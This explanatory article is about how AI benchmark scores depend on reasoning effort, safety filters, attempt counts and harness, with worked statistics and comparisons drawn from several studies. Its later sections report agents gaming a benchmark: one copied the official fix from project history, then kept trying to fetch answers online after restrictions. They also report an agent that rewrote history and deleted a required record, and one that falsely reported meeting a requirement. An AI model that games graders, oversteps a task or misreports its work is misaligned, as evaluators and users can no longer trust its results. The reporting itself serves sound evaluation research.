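# Reporting conditions in AI model evaluations: reasoning effort, safeguards and attempt counts

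## What a benchmark score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. AI developers, outside testers and government institutes run models on benchmarks to measure what the models can do, and publish the results as scores, usually percentages. A score describes a model's performance under particular settings: how much computation the model could use on each task, whether its safety filters were active, and how many attempts it had. These settings are called the score's reporting conditions. Changing any of them can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

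### From tasks to a percentage

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a typical benchmark for AI agents, that is, models that act through software tools over many steps. It has 89 tasks, and the model works on each by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives building a Linux kernel from source code as an example of such a task. One run of the model at one task is an attempt, or trial. A piece of software, the harness, gives the model its instructions, tools and limits and records what happens. (Anthropic separates the harness that runs the whole test from the one that lets the model act as an agent; one word will do for both here.)

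When the attempt ends, a grader decides whether it succeeded. The grader may be a program, a second model with a marking scheme, or a person. Coding benchmarks mostly use programs. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real faults in public software projects. Its grader runs the project's own tests, and a repair counts only if the failing tests pass and the tests that passed before still do. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the score is the average.

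Behind that average stand probabilities. If p₁ is the chance that a single attempt at task 1 succeeds, p₂ the chance for task 2, and so on through N tasks, then the quantity that most scores estimate is

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

Testers can't observe these chances directly, so they estimate them from runs. A single run estimates a task's chance as either 1 or 0. Testers can instead run each task k times and use the share of successes. The average of these shares across tasks, mean@k, estimates the same pass@1 with less noise.

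The chances depend on the settings as well as on the model, so a score is a function with several arguments:

s(model, effort, safeguards, attempts, harness).

"Model X scored 80%" names the model but omits the other four things the score depends on. The last of these includes many details. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a handbook on testing and running such models, asks testers to state the response length limit, the rule for extracting the answer, the prompt, and the exact model version. Its first example is a model that seems unable to solve a task only because the length limit cuts off the response before the answer.

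### One model, four correct scores

Suppose a company tests its model X on a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, some of which concern computer security. The figures are invented.

| Reasoning effort | Safety filters | What counts as solving a task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium | on | a single attempt succeeds | 62% |
| max | on | a single attempt succeeds | 71% |
| max | off | a single attempt succeeds | 78% |
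| max | off | at least one of five attempts succeeds | 90% |

Reasoning effort is a provider's setting for how much computation the model spends on a task. Current models write out intermediate working before they answer, and providers bill for this text in units called tokens. More effort generally means more tokens and a larger bill. The levels have names such as low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and in the example, moving from medium to max raises the score by 9 points. The available levels differ between models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of extra effort, lists one model, GLM-5.2, that offers only high and max, so nobody can test it at medium. The study left out max for all the proprietary models because the runs would have cost too much.

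Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. They include refusals trained into the model and classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or outputs and can block them. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks may also block a harmless computer security exercise, and the benchmark then records a failure on a task the model could have done. Switching the filters off raises model X's score by 7 points. The score with filters off describes the underlying model, while the score with filters on describes the system that users receive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives a real example. The two share the same trained model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with an older model taking over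 the attempts that Fable 5's filters interrupted.

Testers can use repeated attempts to calculate a score in two ways. If they run each task five times and average the results, the expected score stays the same and the noise shrinks. If they instead count a task as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the score is pass@5, which can never be lower than pass@1 and is 12 points higher for model X. "Five attempts per task" could describe either procedure, so readers can't tell from the attempt count alone which one produced the score.

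All four scores are correct, though they differ by up to 28 points. Each row of the table changes one condition, so that condition explains the change in score from the row before. The size of each change applies only to the rows compared. For example, the filters lower model X's score by 7 points at max effort, but they might lower it by less at medium effort, because the model would have failed some of the blocked tasks anyway.

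### Who publishes scores, and what readers want from them

Developers publish scores when they release a model, in a launch post and often in a system card, the document in which they report their tests. The headline number is the single figure that a launch post, summary table or news report gives for a model on a benchmark. The conditions behind it may appear elsewhere. In the system card for Mythos 5, the caption of the summary table gives max effort and an average over five attempts as the standard for Mythos 5 results "unless otherwise noted". The 88% on Terminal-Bench is an exception, and the section on that benchmark, two pages later, lists the effort as high. For models from other companies, Anthropic generally took its figures from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, so scores in the same row can come from tests run under different conditions.

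Independent testers run models themselves. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* states that the firm runs all of its own evaluations, and lists cost, response time and token use among its measures, along with the performance score. Artificial Analysis, another such firm, gives its general testing parameters and the version of every benchmark it uses on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Public leaderboards collect many models' scores on one benchmark. Harbor, for example, maintains the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

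People use benchmark scores for at least three purposes. Some are choosing a product, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, mentions decisions on procurement and implementation. Others want to know how fast the field is moving. Governments, developers and safety researchers use scores to judge whether a model has become dangerous. NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, has nine countries and the European Union as members. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), starts with purpose and says that the reason for an evaluation shapes every later decision, from the choice of benchmark to how results are scored and reported.

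A buyer needs a score for the deployed system, measured at an effort level the buyer is willing to pay for and with as many attempts as the job allows. If software gets one chance to process a customer's refund, a score that allows five attempts is a poor guide to how well it will do. For model X, the relevant score for a buyer on a tight budget is 62%.

For tracking progress from one model to the next, keeping the test conditions constant matters more than whether they are generous or strict. But uniform conditions can still be unfair to some models. NAAIMES recommends that testers always grade outputs in the same way, but is more cautious about fixing the prompts and settings, because testers learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly.

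When a test is used to judge danger, a score that is too low is a worse error than one that is too high. An attacker may find a way around the filters, pay for the highest effort and try again after every failure, so the relevant figure for model X is nearer 90% than 62%. NAAIMES similarly suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also asks testers to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test. Anthropic's choices in the system card are broadly consistent with this. It tested Mythos 5 where it wanted to show the underlying capabilities and Fable 5 where it wanted to match what general users get.

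### Series, and why subtraction fails across them

A series is a set of scores obtained under the same conditions. Within a series, a reader may subtract one score from another or join the scores into a trend. Across two series the subtraction gives a number, but the number mixes two things. Write c for one set of conditions and d for another. Then

s(X, c) − s(Y, d) = [s(X, d) − s(Y, d)] + [s(X, c) − s(X, d)].

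The first bracket is the difference between the models, and the second is the effect of the conditions on model X. Suppose model Y scores 75% at medium effort with filters on and a single attempt. The maker of model X advertises a score of 78%, obtained at max effort with filters off, but X scores 62% under Y's conditions. X's apparent 3-point lead is the sum of a 13-point deficit under Y's conditions and a 16-point gain from the more generous ones, and a reader who knows only the 78% and the 75% can't calculate either part.

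Changing a single setting, such as reasoning effort, can change how models rank. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index at max effort, but that at xhigh, one step lower, "everyone is tied at 62".

Scores that share a benchmark name do not necessarily form a series either. Anthropic made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task with the mini-SWE-agent harness, while *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* used one attempt per task and the Terminus-2 harness. The benchmark version can also differ. Artificial Analysis now builds its index on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and lists version 2.1 as a legacy evaluation, and a difference between scores on the two versions would reflect changes in the tasks as well as the models.

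### Sampling error

Even within a series, small differences in score can be due to chance. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next under the same settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under identical settings. Depending on the agent, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, did not help. At temperature 0, where the output should in theory never vary, one agent still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small variations of their own.

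The usual measure of this noise is the standard error: roughly, how far a measured score typically lies from the score that endless repetition would give. For one attempt with chance p of success, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. It is therefore at most

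√(0.25 / n).

The standard error of a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score is at most 5.3 points with one attempt at each of the 89 tasks, and at most 2.4 points with five attempts at each (445 in all). Making five times as many attempts reduces this maximum by a factor of only about 2.2, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts.

Scores far from 50% are less noisy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s over n attempts as √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Mythos 5 scored 88% over 445 attempts, so its standard error is 1.5 points and its interval runs from about 85% to 91%. Anthropic reports 82.7% for its older model Opus 4.8, also from 445 attempts at high effort. Mythos 5 therefore leads by 5.3 points, with a margin of error of 4.6 points either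 way, so the lead is probably real on these tasks. With only one attempt per task, the margin would have been 10.4 points, and the same lead could easily have been luck.

When the question concerns only those 89 tasks, these formulas overestimate the noise, if anything, because tasks that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails add hardly any. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the agent built on the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, about half the ceiling of 2.2 for 500 attempts.

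Most readers, however, want to know how well a model does on this kind of work in general, and 445 attempts measure that less precisely than their number suggests. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the larger error because the tasks are themselves a sample. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. In his worked example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, the variance with five attempts per task is 47% of the variance with one. For 89 tasks, that gives a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 if all 445 attempts were independent. Even unlimited attempts would not reduce it below 3.1 points without more tasks.

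This matters more for published rankings when the scores are close. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The problem is greater for benchmarks with few, long tasks. On one particle-physics task in *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at the same default effort earned between 8% and 89% of the score of an expert's analysis.

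## Reasoning effort: what the setting changes and how scores respond

A program that calls a model through its provider's interface sends the effort level as a parameter with the prompt. The trained network is the same at every level. The level affects how much the model writes before it answers and, when the model acts as an agent, how many steps it takes and what it does in each one.

### What a higher level adds

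For a single question, a higher effort level usually means only that the model reasons for longer before answering. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* measured the effects of changing the level while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. On AIME 2026, a set of 30 mathematics competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 25.3% correctly with reasoning switched off, 75.7% at low and 96.7% at xhigh.

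An agent works in a loop. The model issues a command, the harness runs it, and the result goes back to the model in the next call. Every call includes the history of the attempt so far, and the provider bills this as input tokens. If the opening instructions take b tokens and each step adds another a tokens, an attempt of n calls sends the model

n·b + a·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total. In a long attempt the second term dominates, so twice as many calls mean roughly four times as much rereading.

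The charges for GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model from the same family, roughly match this arithmetic. They come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to software projects that is similar in form to SWE-bench Verified. On the tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, raising the setting from low to xhigh increased the average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4, a factor of 1.9. Input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, a factor of 3.5. Charges for the text Sol wrote rose from about $0.10 to $0.64 per task, which is roughly three times as much per call. Sol therefore took more steps at xhigh and thought longer at each one.

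Many of the extra steps are checks. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label what agents did in a sample of attempts, and the share of activity spent on evaluating work changed more than the share for any other category. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 itself passed at both the lowest and highest effort levels, it averaged 6.6 verification steps per attempt at the lowest level and 12.3 at the highest. On tasks that it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

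Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low. The attempts without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as those at low, because the longer history added more to the cost than omitting reasoning tokens saved.

### Labels belong to one provider and one version

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* lists several methods developers use to implement the effort setting. The gpt-oss models were trained to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. With Qwen3, the serving software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, while Inkling's used a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token. "High" is a position on each model's own scale, so two models at "high" may use very different amounts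 of computation. None of these methods guarantees that a higher level will do at least as well as a lower one on every task.

Some models run at a different effort level from the one requested. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), the company TextQL's benchmark for data-analysis agents, reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high. GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high. A tester who requested medium from all five models would therefore run three of them at high.

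Asking for the top level doesn't solve this. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on requests that scientists had sent to an AI service, and requested max wherever a model offered it. This rule is consistent, but it doesn't give the nine models the same amount of computation.

An effort label can also change meaning between versions of a model. *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (Mühlbacher, 2026) compared effort levels on more than 150 web-research tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, high effort cost $0.46 per task, against $0.31 at low effort, and took slightly less time. With Opus 4.6, high effort cost $0.55, against $0.24 at low effort, and took 2.5 times as long. The ratio of high-effort to low-effort cost therefore rose from 1.5 to 2.3, which a change in the price per token can't explain if it applied equally at both levels. Anthropic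 may have redefined the levels, or the newer model may have responded more strongly to them. Either way, a customer who kept the setting at high after upgrading was buying a different amount of work.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* is the broadest of these comparisons. It covered three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Luna and Terra), Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of its four benchmarks, AIME and GPQA Diamond, consist of single questions. The researchers averaged results over ten attempts at each AIME problem and four at each of GPQA Diamond's 198 graduate-level science questions. The other two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, test agents. Because of budget limits, the researchers made only one attempt per agent task at each effort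 level and used 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four from each of 11 software projects.

Two of the GPT-5.6 models show how differently scores can respond (all figures are percentages):

| Benchmark and model | none | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026, Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, Luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
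| GPQA Diamond, Sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |

Luna gains more than Sol partly because it has more room to improve. Sol answers 96.7% of the AIME problems correctly at low effort, so higher effort can add only about three points. On Terminal-Bench, Luna's rise from 44 solved tasks at low to 63 at xhigh is too large to put down to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores (39% to 60% at low, 61% to 79% at xhigh) don't overlap.

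Sol's score on Terminal-Bench fell at the last step, from 76 solved tasks at high to 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high and failed eight that it had solved. Only these 13 tasks help show which level is better. If the two levels were equally good, each of the 13 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. The drop is therefore no evidence that xhigh is worse than high. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling gained 21 questions and lost five between low and medium, counting a question as solved if any of the four attempts was correct. By the same calculation, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 400 times.

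The researchers checked whether such losses survive repetition using the published results of DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Even so, each of the five models they could compare lost at least one task at every step up. Sonnet 5 went from 90 solved tasks at high to 85 at xhigh, gaining seven and losing 12. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time. The researchers say the losses occur at rates comparable to chance and call them "observed reversals" rather than systematic decreases. The losses don't show that extra effort made the tasks harder for the model, but they still matter to somebody who runs a task once, because a more expensive attempt may fail where a cheaper one would have worked.

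The study's largest rise was also on DeepSWE. With two tries per task, Luna succeeded on 2.8% of the tasks at low effort and 70.6% at xhigh. Noise can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and a reader who saw only Luna's AIME results would not have expected it.

The finding on cost is firmer than the finding on lost tasks. To isolate wasted spending, the researchers looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where higher effort could not have improved the result. The highest level still cost more, by a factor of up to 42 for one combination of model and benchmark. The increase was typically much smaller. Sol's cost on these tasks, for example, rose 2.5-fold between low and xhigh on Terminal-Bench and 4.5-fold on SWE-Bench Pro. This suggests that the setting acts more as a multiplier on computation, whatever the task's difficulty, than as a ceiling that easy tasks don't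 reach.

The researchers propose starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds a failure. On the Terminal-Bench tasks they compared, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. The policy matched or beat the highest level on every benchmark, but this was nearly guaranteed because the researchers reconstructed it from existing runs and counted a success whenever either run succeeded. It also gives the model a second attempt, so its score doesn't belong in a series with single-attempt scores. On DeepSWE, where the data allowed a fairer comparison, two tries at xhigh beat one at low followed by one at xhigh. For Sol, the scores were 79.9% and 76.8%, at costs of $6.04 and $3.80 per task. Letting the model choose its own level from the task description was not consistently better than choosing at random.

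Five of the six researchers work at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, and the sixth did the research as an intern there. The company charges by the token, so it has little obvious interest in telling customers to use fewer. Comparisons between the proprietary and open-weight models need more care. The open-weight models ran mainly on Together AI's service, and on Terminal-Bench they had three to nine times the standard time limit to allow for slower responses. Each model had the same limit at every effort level, so the limits don't bias comparisons between levels in the same way.

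### Higher effort and answer retrieval

On SWE-Bench Pro, some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from looking up the existing fix. Each task gives the agent a copy of a software project with a bug. The standard copies can include the project's later history, including the developers' own fix, which an agent can find and copy. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that Sol read this fix on 15.9% of the 44 tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

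On one task in the Open Library project, Sol with reasoning off worked out the fix from the bug report and the code, using 15 calls at a cost of $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then listed the project's entire history and found the official fix. It overwrote its own file with that version and confirmed that the two matched byte for byte, using 27 calls in total at a cost of $1.00. The grader recorded a success in both cases.

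The researchers then removed the history, restricted the agents' network access to a list of approved software sources, and ran the same tasks again. Sol still tried to look up the answer online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1% at low, but the restrictions blocked the attempts. Its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. It failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved no new ones, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. All eight models scored 11.4 to 29.5 points lower at their highest effort level than they had before the restrictions.

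The published scores also make it possible to work out how much of the benefit of effort remained after the correction. The table gives the change in score from each model's lowest reasoning level to its highest, in percentage points:

| Model | Levels compared | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low to xhigh | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low to xhigh | +15.9 | +11.4 |
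| GPT-5.6 Sol | low to xhigh | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low to xhigh | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | high to max | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | low to max | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | low to max | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low to max | +25.0 | +18.2 |

When the models had no access to the answers, the apparent gain from higher effort on these tasks shrank for every model. The average gain fell from 26 points to 8, a drop of about two thirds.

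The individual rows are imprecise. With 44 tasks and one attempt at each, Sol's corrected score of 59.1% has an interval from 44% to 72%, and a zero in the last column could easily hide a gain of ten points. The network restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate research. Sol with reasoning off also did much worse on the corrected tasks, falling from 65.9% to 43.2%, so the pattern is not entirely consistent. But the shrinkage occurs in all eight models, and the counts of how often Sol opened the reference fix provide an explanation. On a benchmark with a leak like this one, scores that rise with effort partly reflect how persistently the model searches.

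### Data analysis, particle physics and web research

The tasks of Tomitsuka and colleagues offer no answer to copy. They simulated a food delivery company in New York and gave agents its records, spread over 235 tables, with questions such as which accounts to ban for fraud or how many courier hours to expect next month. The agent files a decision, and a grader scores it from 0 to 100, in many tasks by what the decision would have earned or lost in the simulation. The benchmark has 210 tasks, and each model attempted each task once at every level. Mean scores for nine of the 14 models were:

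| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | – | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
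| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

A dash marks a level that the model doesn't offer. For Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the last column holds the developer's maximum setting.

All seven GPT-6 and Claude models with several effort levels improved at every step. From high to extra-high, they gained between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Most of these gains are too small to trust individually, because the margin of error for comparing two leading models on the same tasks is about six points either way. Sonnet 5.5's gain of 11.5 points is well outside that margin. If the step from high to extra-high had no effect, the probability of all seven models improving would be 1 in 128. Scores for Gemini, Qwen and Muse Spark are flat after medium. Their drops are all under two points, and the researchers don't attribute them to effort.

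The ranking depends on effort here too. At low effort, Sonnet 5.5 scores below both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. When each model runs at its highest effort level, Sonnet 5.5 has about twice their score.

There is much less evidence from particle physics. *HEP-Ex-Bench* ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times at each of four effort levels on a task about the mass of the Higgs boson. At low effort, no session scored above 11% of the expert's score. The averages at medium, high and max were 36%, 49% and 38%, so scores appear to peak at high effort and then decline.

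The difference in scores between the three levels probably isn't a real effect. The three medium sessions average 36% and, as the previous section mentioned, range from 8% to 89%, so the remaining session must have scored about 11%. The standard error of that average is about 27 points, twice the largest difference between the three levels. If scores at the other levels vary as much, it would take nearly a hundred sessions at each level to distinguish a 13-point gap from noise. Even the contrast between low and medium depends on one good session, because the other two at medium did no better than those at low. The only clear difference is that sessions at max cost more, averaging $69 compared with $34 at medium.

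The claim that higher effort hurts accuracy has been most prominent in web research. *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reported that GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort, 48.6% at medium and 48.1% at high, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 49.9% to 47.9%. The post describes GPT-5's loss as three points, but its own figures give 1.5. In the follow-up, Mühlbacher found that Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.5 did not change.

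Neither post gives error bars. With about 150 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of a score near 50% can be as high as 4.1 points. Using the same tasks at both levels makes the comparison more precise than using two separate samples, but probably not precise enough to establish a difference of 1.5 points. Only Sonnet 4.6's gain comes near the size of the noise. The safer reading is that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing measurable from a higher level and cost more, by 56% for GPT-5 and nearly threefold for Gemini. A buyer can use this result whether or not higher effort also lowers scores. The result also suits the product of Mühlbacher's employer, FutureSearch, which sells web-research agents and says it chooses their default settings for accuracy per dollar. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash have since had successors.

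### Why curves rise, flatten or fall

Checking helps when it brings in evidence that the model didn't already have. In one task from Tomitsuka and colleagues, models had to produce a table showing whether discount offers had paid off, separately for members and non-members of a loyalty scheme. This was difficult because members whose payments had failed lost their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed in the records for weeks. Only three of the 47 combinations of model and effort level produced the right table: Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all at extra-high. The same models failed at low, medium and high.

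GPT-6.1 Sol at extra-high effort began with the contract dates, as many of the failing runs did. It then compared its list with a day's orders, found 1,057 that should have carried a member benefit and didn't, and rebuilt the list twice until almost nothing conflicted. Opus 5.5 at high effort also ran a check, but it only confirmed that orders with a benefit belonged to people it had counted as members, which couldn't reveal anyone it had wrongly included.

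More computation helps less when the model has misunderstood what it should achieve. Another task asked where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. At extra-high effort, Astra ran a sophisticated statistical analysis and cut the bonuses that brought in the fewest courier hours. But the company paid the bonuses to avoid more expensive surge pay, and the plan scored zero. Stating in the prompt what the bonuses were for, and that the records contained a usable experiment, raised the average score across all models and effort levels from 18.5 to 61.7, a much larger gain than any single step up in effort produced.

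Curves also flatten when models reach a limit of the test or of their own design. The more an agent reasons and reads, the sooner it fills its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. All 65 runs that filled the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, and they made up about a tenth of that model's runs. Muse Spark 1.3 accounted for 43 of the 56 runs that reached the 500-turn cap. Tomitsuka and colleagues suspect that long histories also bury the original instructions under query results, but they didn't test this.

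Some failures at high effort come from work that nobody asked for. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* describes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent had to remove sensitive data from a project. GLM-5.2 at max ran more checks than at its lower level, but it also rewrote the project's history, which deleted a record that the grader required it to preserve. The lower-effort attempt passed. In a task about designing DNA sequences, Sol's highest-effort attempt reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the grader found that it did not. In both cases the model tested its work against its own understanding of the task, so more of the same testing couldn't expose the error. These are single attempts, chosen as illustrations, so they show how extra effort can lead to failure but not how often it does. The study also cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents,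 which found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most of its runs.

Time and spending limits penalize high effort. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, so a model that thinks longer at every step has time for fewer steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers followed the benchmark's rule that a repair that passes all the tests still counts as a failure if the attempt cost more than $5. High-effort attempts are the most likely to exceed that limit. The effort level at which scores start to fall therefore depends partly on the test's limits, and under looser limits the same model's score could still be rising at that level.

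## Which effort level becomes the headline

A launch table usually has one cell for each model and benchmark, but a model with five effort levels can have five different scores. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, ranged from 49.4% at low effort to 70.8% at xhigh. The developer has to pick one score or find another way to present them.

A developer can headline the score at maximum effort, which shows what the model can do when time and money hardly matter. The score at the default level, which users get if they change nothing, shows what an ordinary customer can expect. A developer can also report the score at the best level for each benchmark, which shows how well the model does once somebody has tuned the setting to that test. Because scores don't always rise with effort, the best level may be below the maximum and may vary between benchmarks. Instead of a single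 figure, a developer can plot the score at every level against its cost. Buyers can then look up the score for their own budget or compare two models at equal cost.

### The levels in one system card

Anthropic uses more than one of these options in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the summary table's caption, max is the standard effort level for Mythos 5, but the text gives other levels for some benchmarks. Here are the results for Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four coding benchmarks from the card. FrontierCode comes from the company Cognition, and CursorBench comes from the code editor company Cursor.

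| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Effort | GPT-5.5 | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | max | 58.6% | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | high | 83.4% | not given |
| FrontierCode (Diamond subset) | 29.3% | xhigh | 5.7% | xhigh |
| CursorBench | 72.9% | max | 64.3% | highest published |

The FrontierCode row of the summary table lists 29.3% for Fable 5 and no score for Mythos 5. The caption gives a standard effort level only for Mythos 5, so the table alone doesn't show which level produced the 29.3%. Six other rows also have a score only for Fable 5.

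Anthropic had three figures to choose from for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, measured 81% at xhigh effort with the mini-SWE-agent harness, and Anthropic measured 83% with the same harness and effort. The third figure, 83.4%, came from OpenAI's Codex harness. Anthropic put this highest figure in the table, so its choice doesn't inflate its lead over GPT-5.5.

Anthropic doesn't say why it tested its own models at high effort on this benchmark. Time limits are a plausible reason, since according to the card, at xhigh effort Anthropic's previous harness had 2.7 times as many timeouts as the new one.

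Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which it said Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated vending machine business. The correction changed the level from max to high. Anthropic had therefore compared several levels on this benchmark and picked out the best, which was not the highest.

Journalists sometimes repeat scores without their effort levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, but gives no effort level for either score. The first score was measured at max effort and the second at xhigh. (In the system card, 80.3% is Mythos 5's score, and Fable 5's is 80%.) The article does mention that Fable 5 leads on FrontierCode at medium effort.

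### Scores plotted against cost

For three of the four benchmarks, Anthropic also plots the results at different effort levels. The plots for SWE-bench Pro and CursorBench show the score against the average cost per task. The FrontierCode plots show the pass rate against the average number of output tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. A straight rising line on these plots means that each equal gain in pass rate multiplies the number of tokens by the same factor.

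An output-token axis and a cost axis can lead to different conclusions. Output tokens don't include the history that an agent rereads at every step, or reflect differences in price between models. A cost axis accounts for both, but if a developer cuts its prices, every point on the curve moves left even though the model hasn't changed.

Plots also help readers check claims about effort levels. Anthropic writes that Fable 5 leads on CursorBench at every level from medium upward, but this comparison matches levels only by name. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about FrontierCode, that Fable 5 at medium beats every other model at any level. That claim doesn't depend on how the models' levels correspond, though Fable 5 could still be more expensive.

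Results at even two effort levels let a buyer compare the gain in score with the extra tokens used, which a high-effort result alone does not. Anthropic introduced its effort setting with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*, the new model at medium effort matched the older Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 points with 48% fewer. Going from medium to high effort therefore added 4.3 points and slightly more than doubled the tokens used, from 24% of Sonnet's total to 52%.

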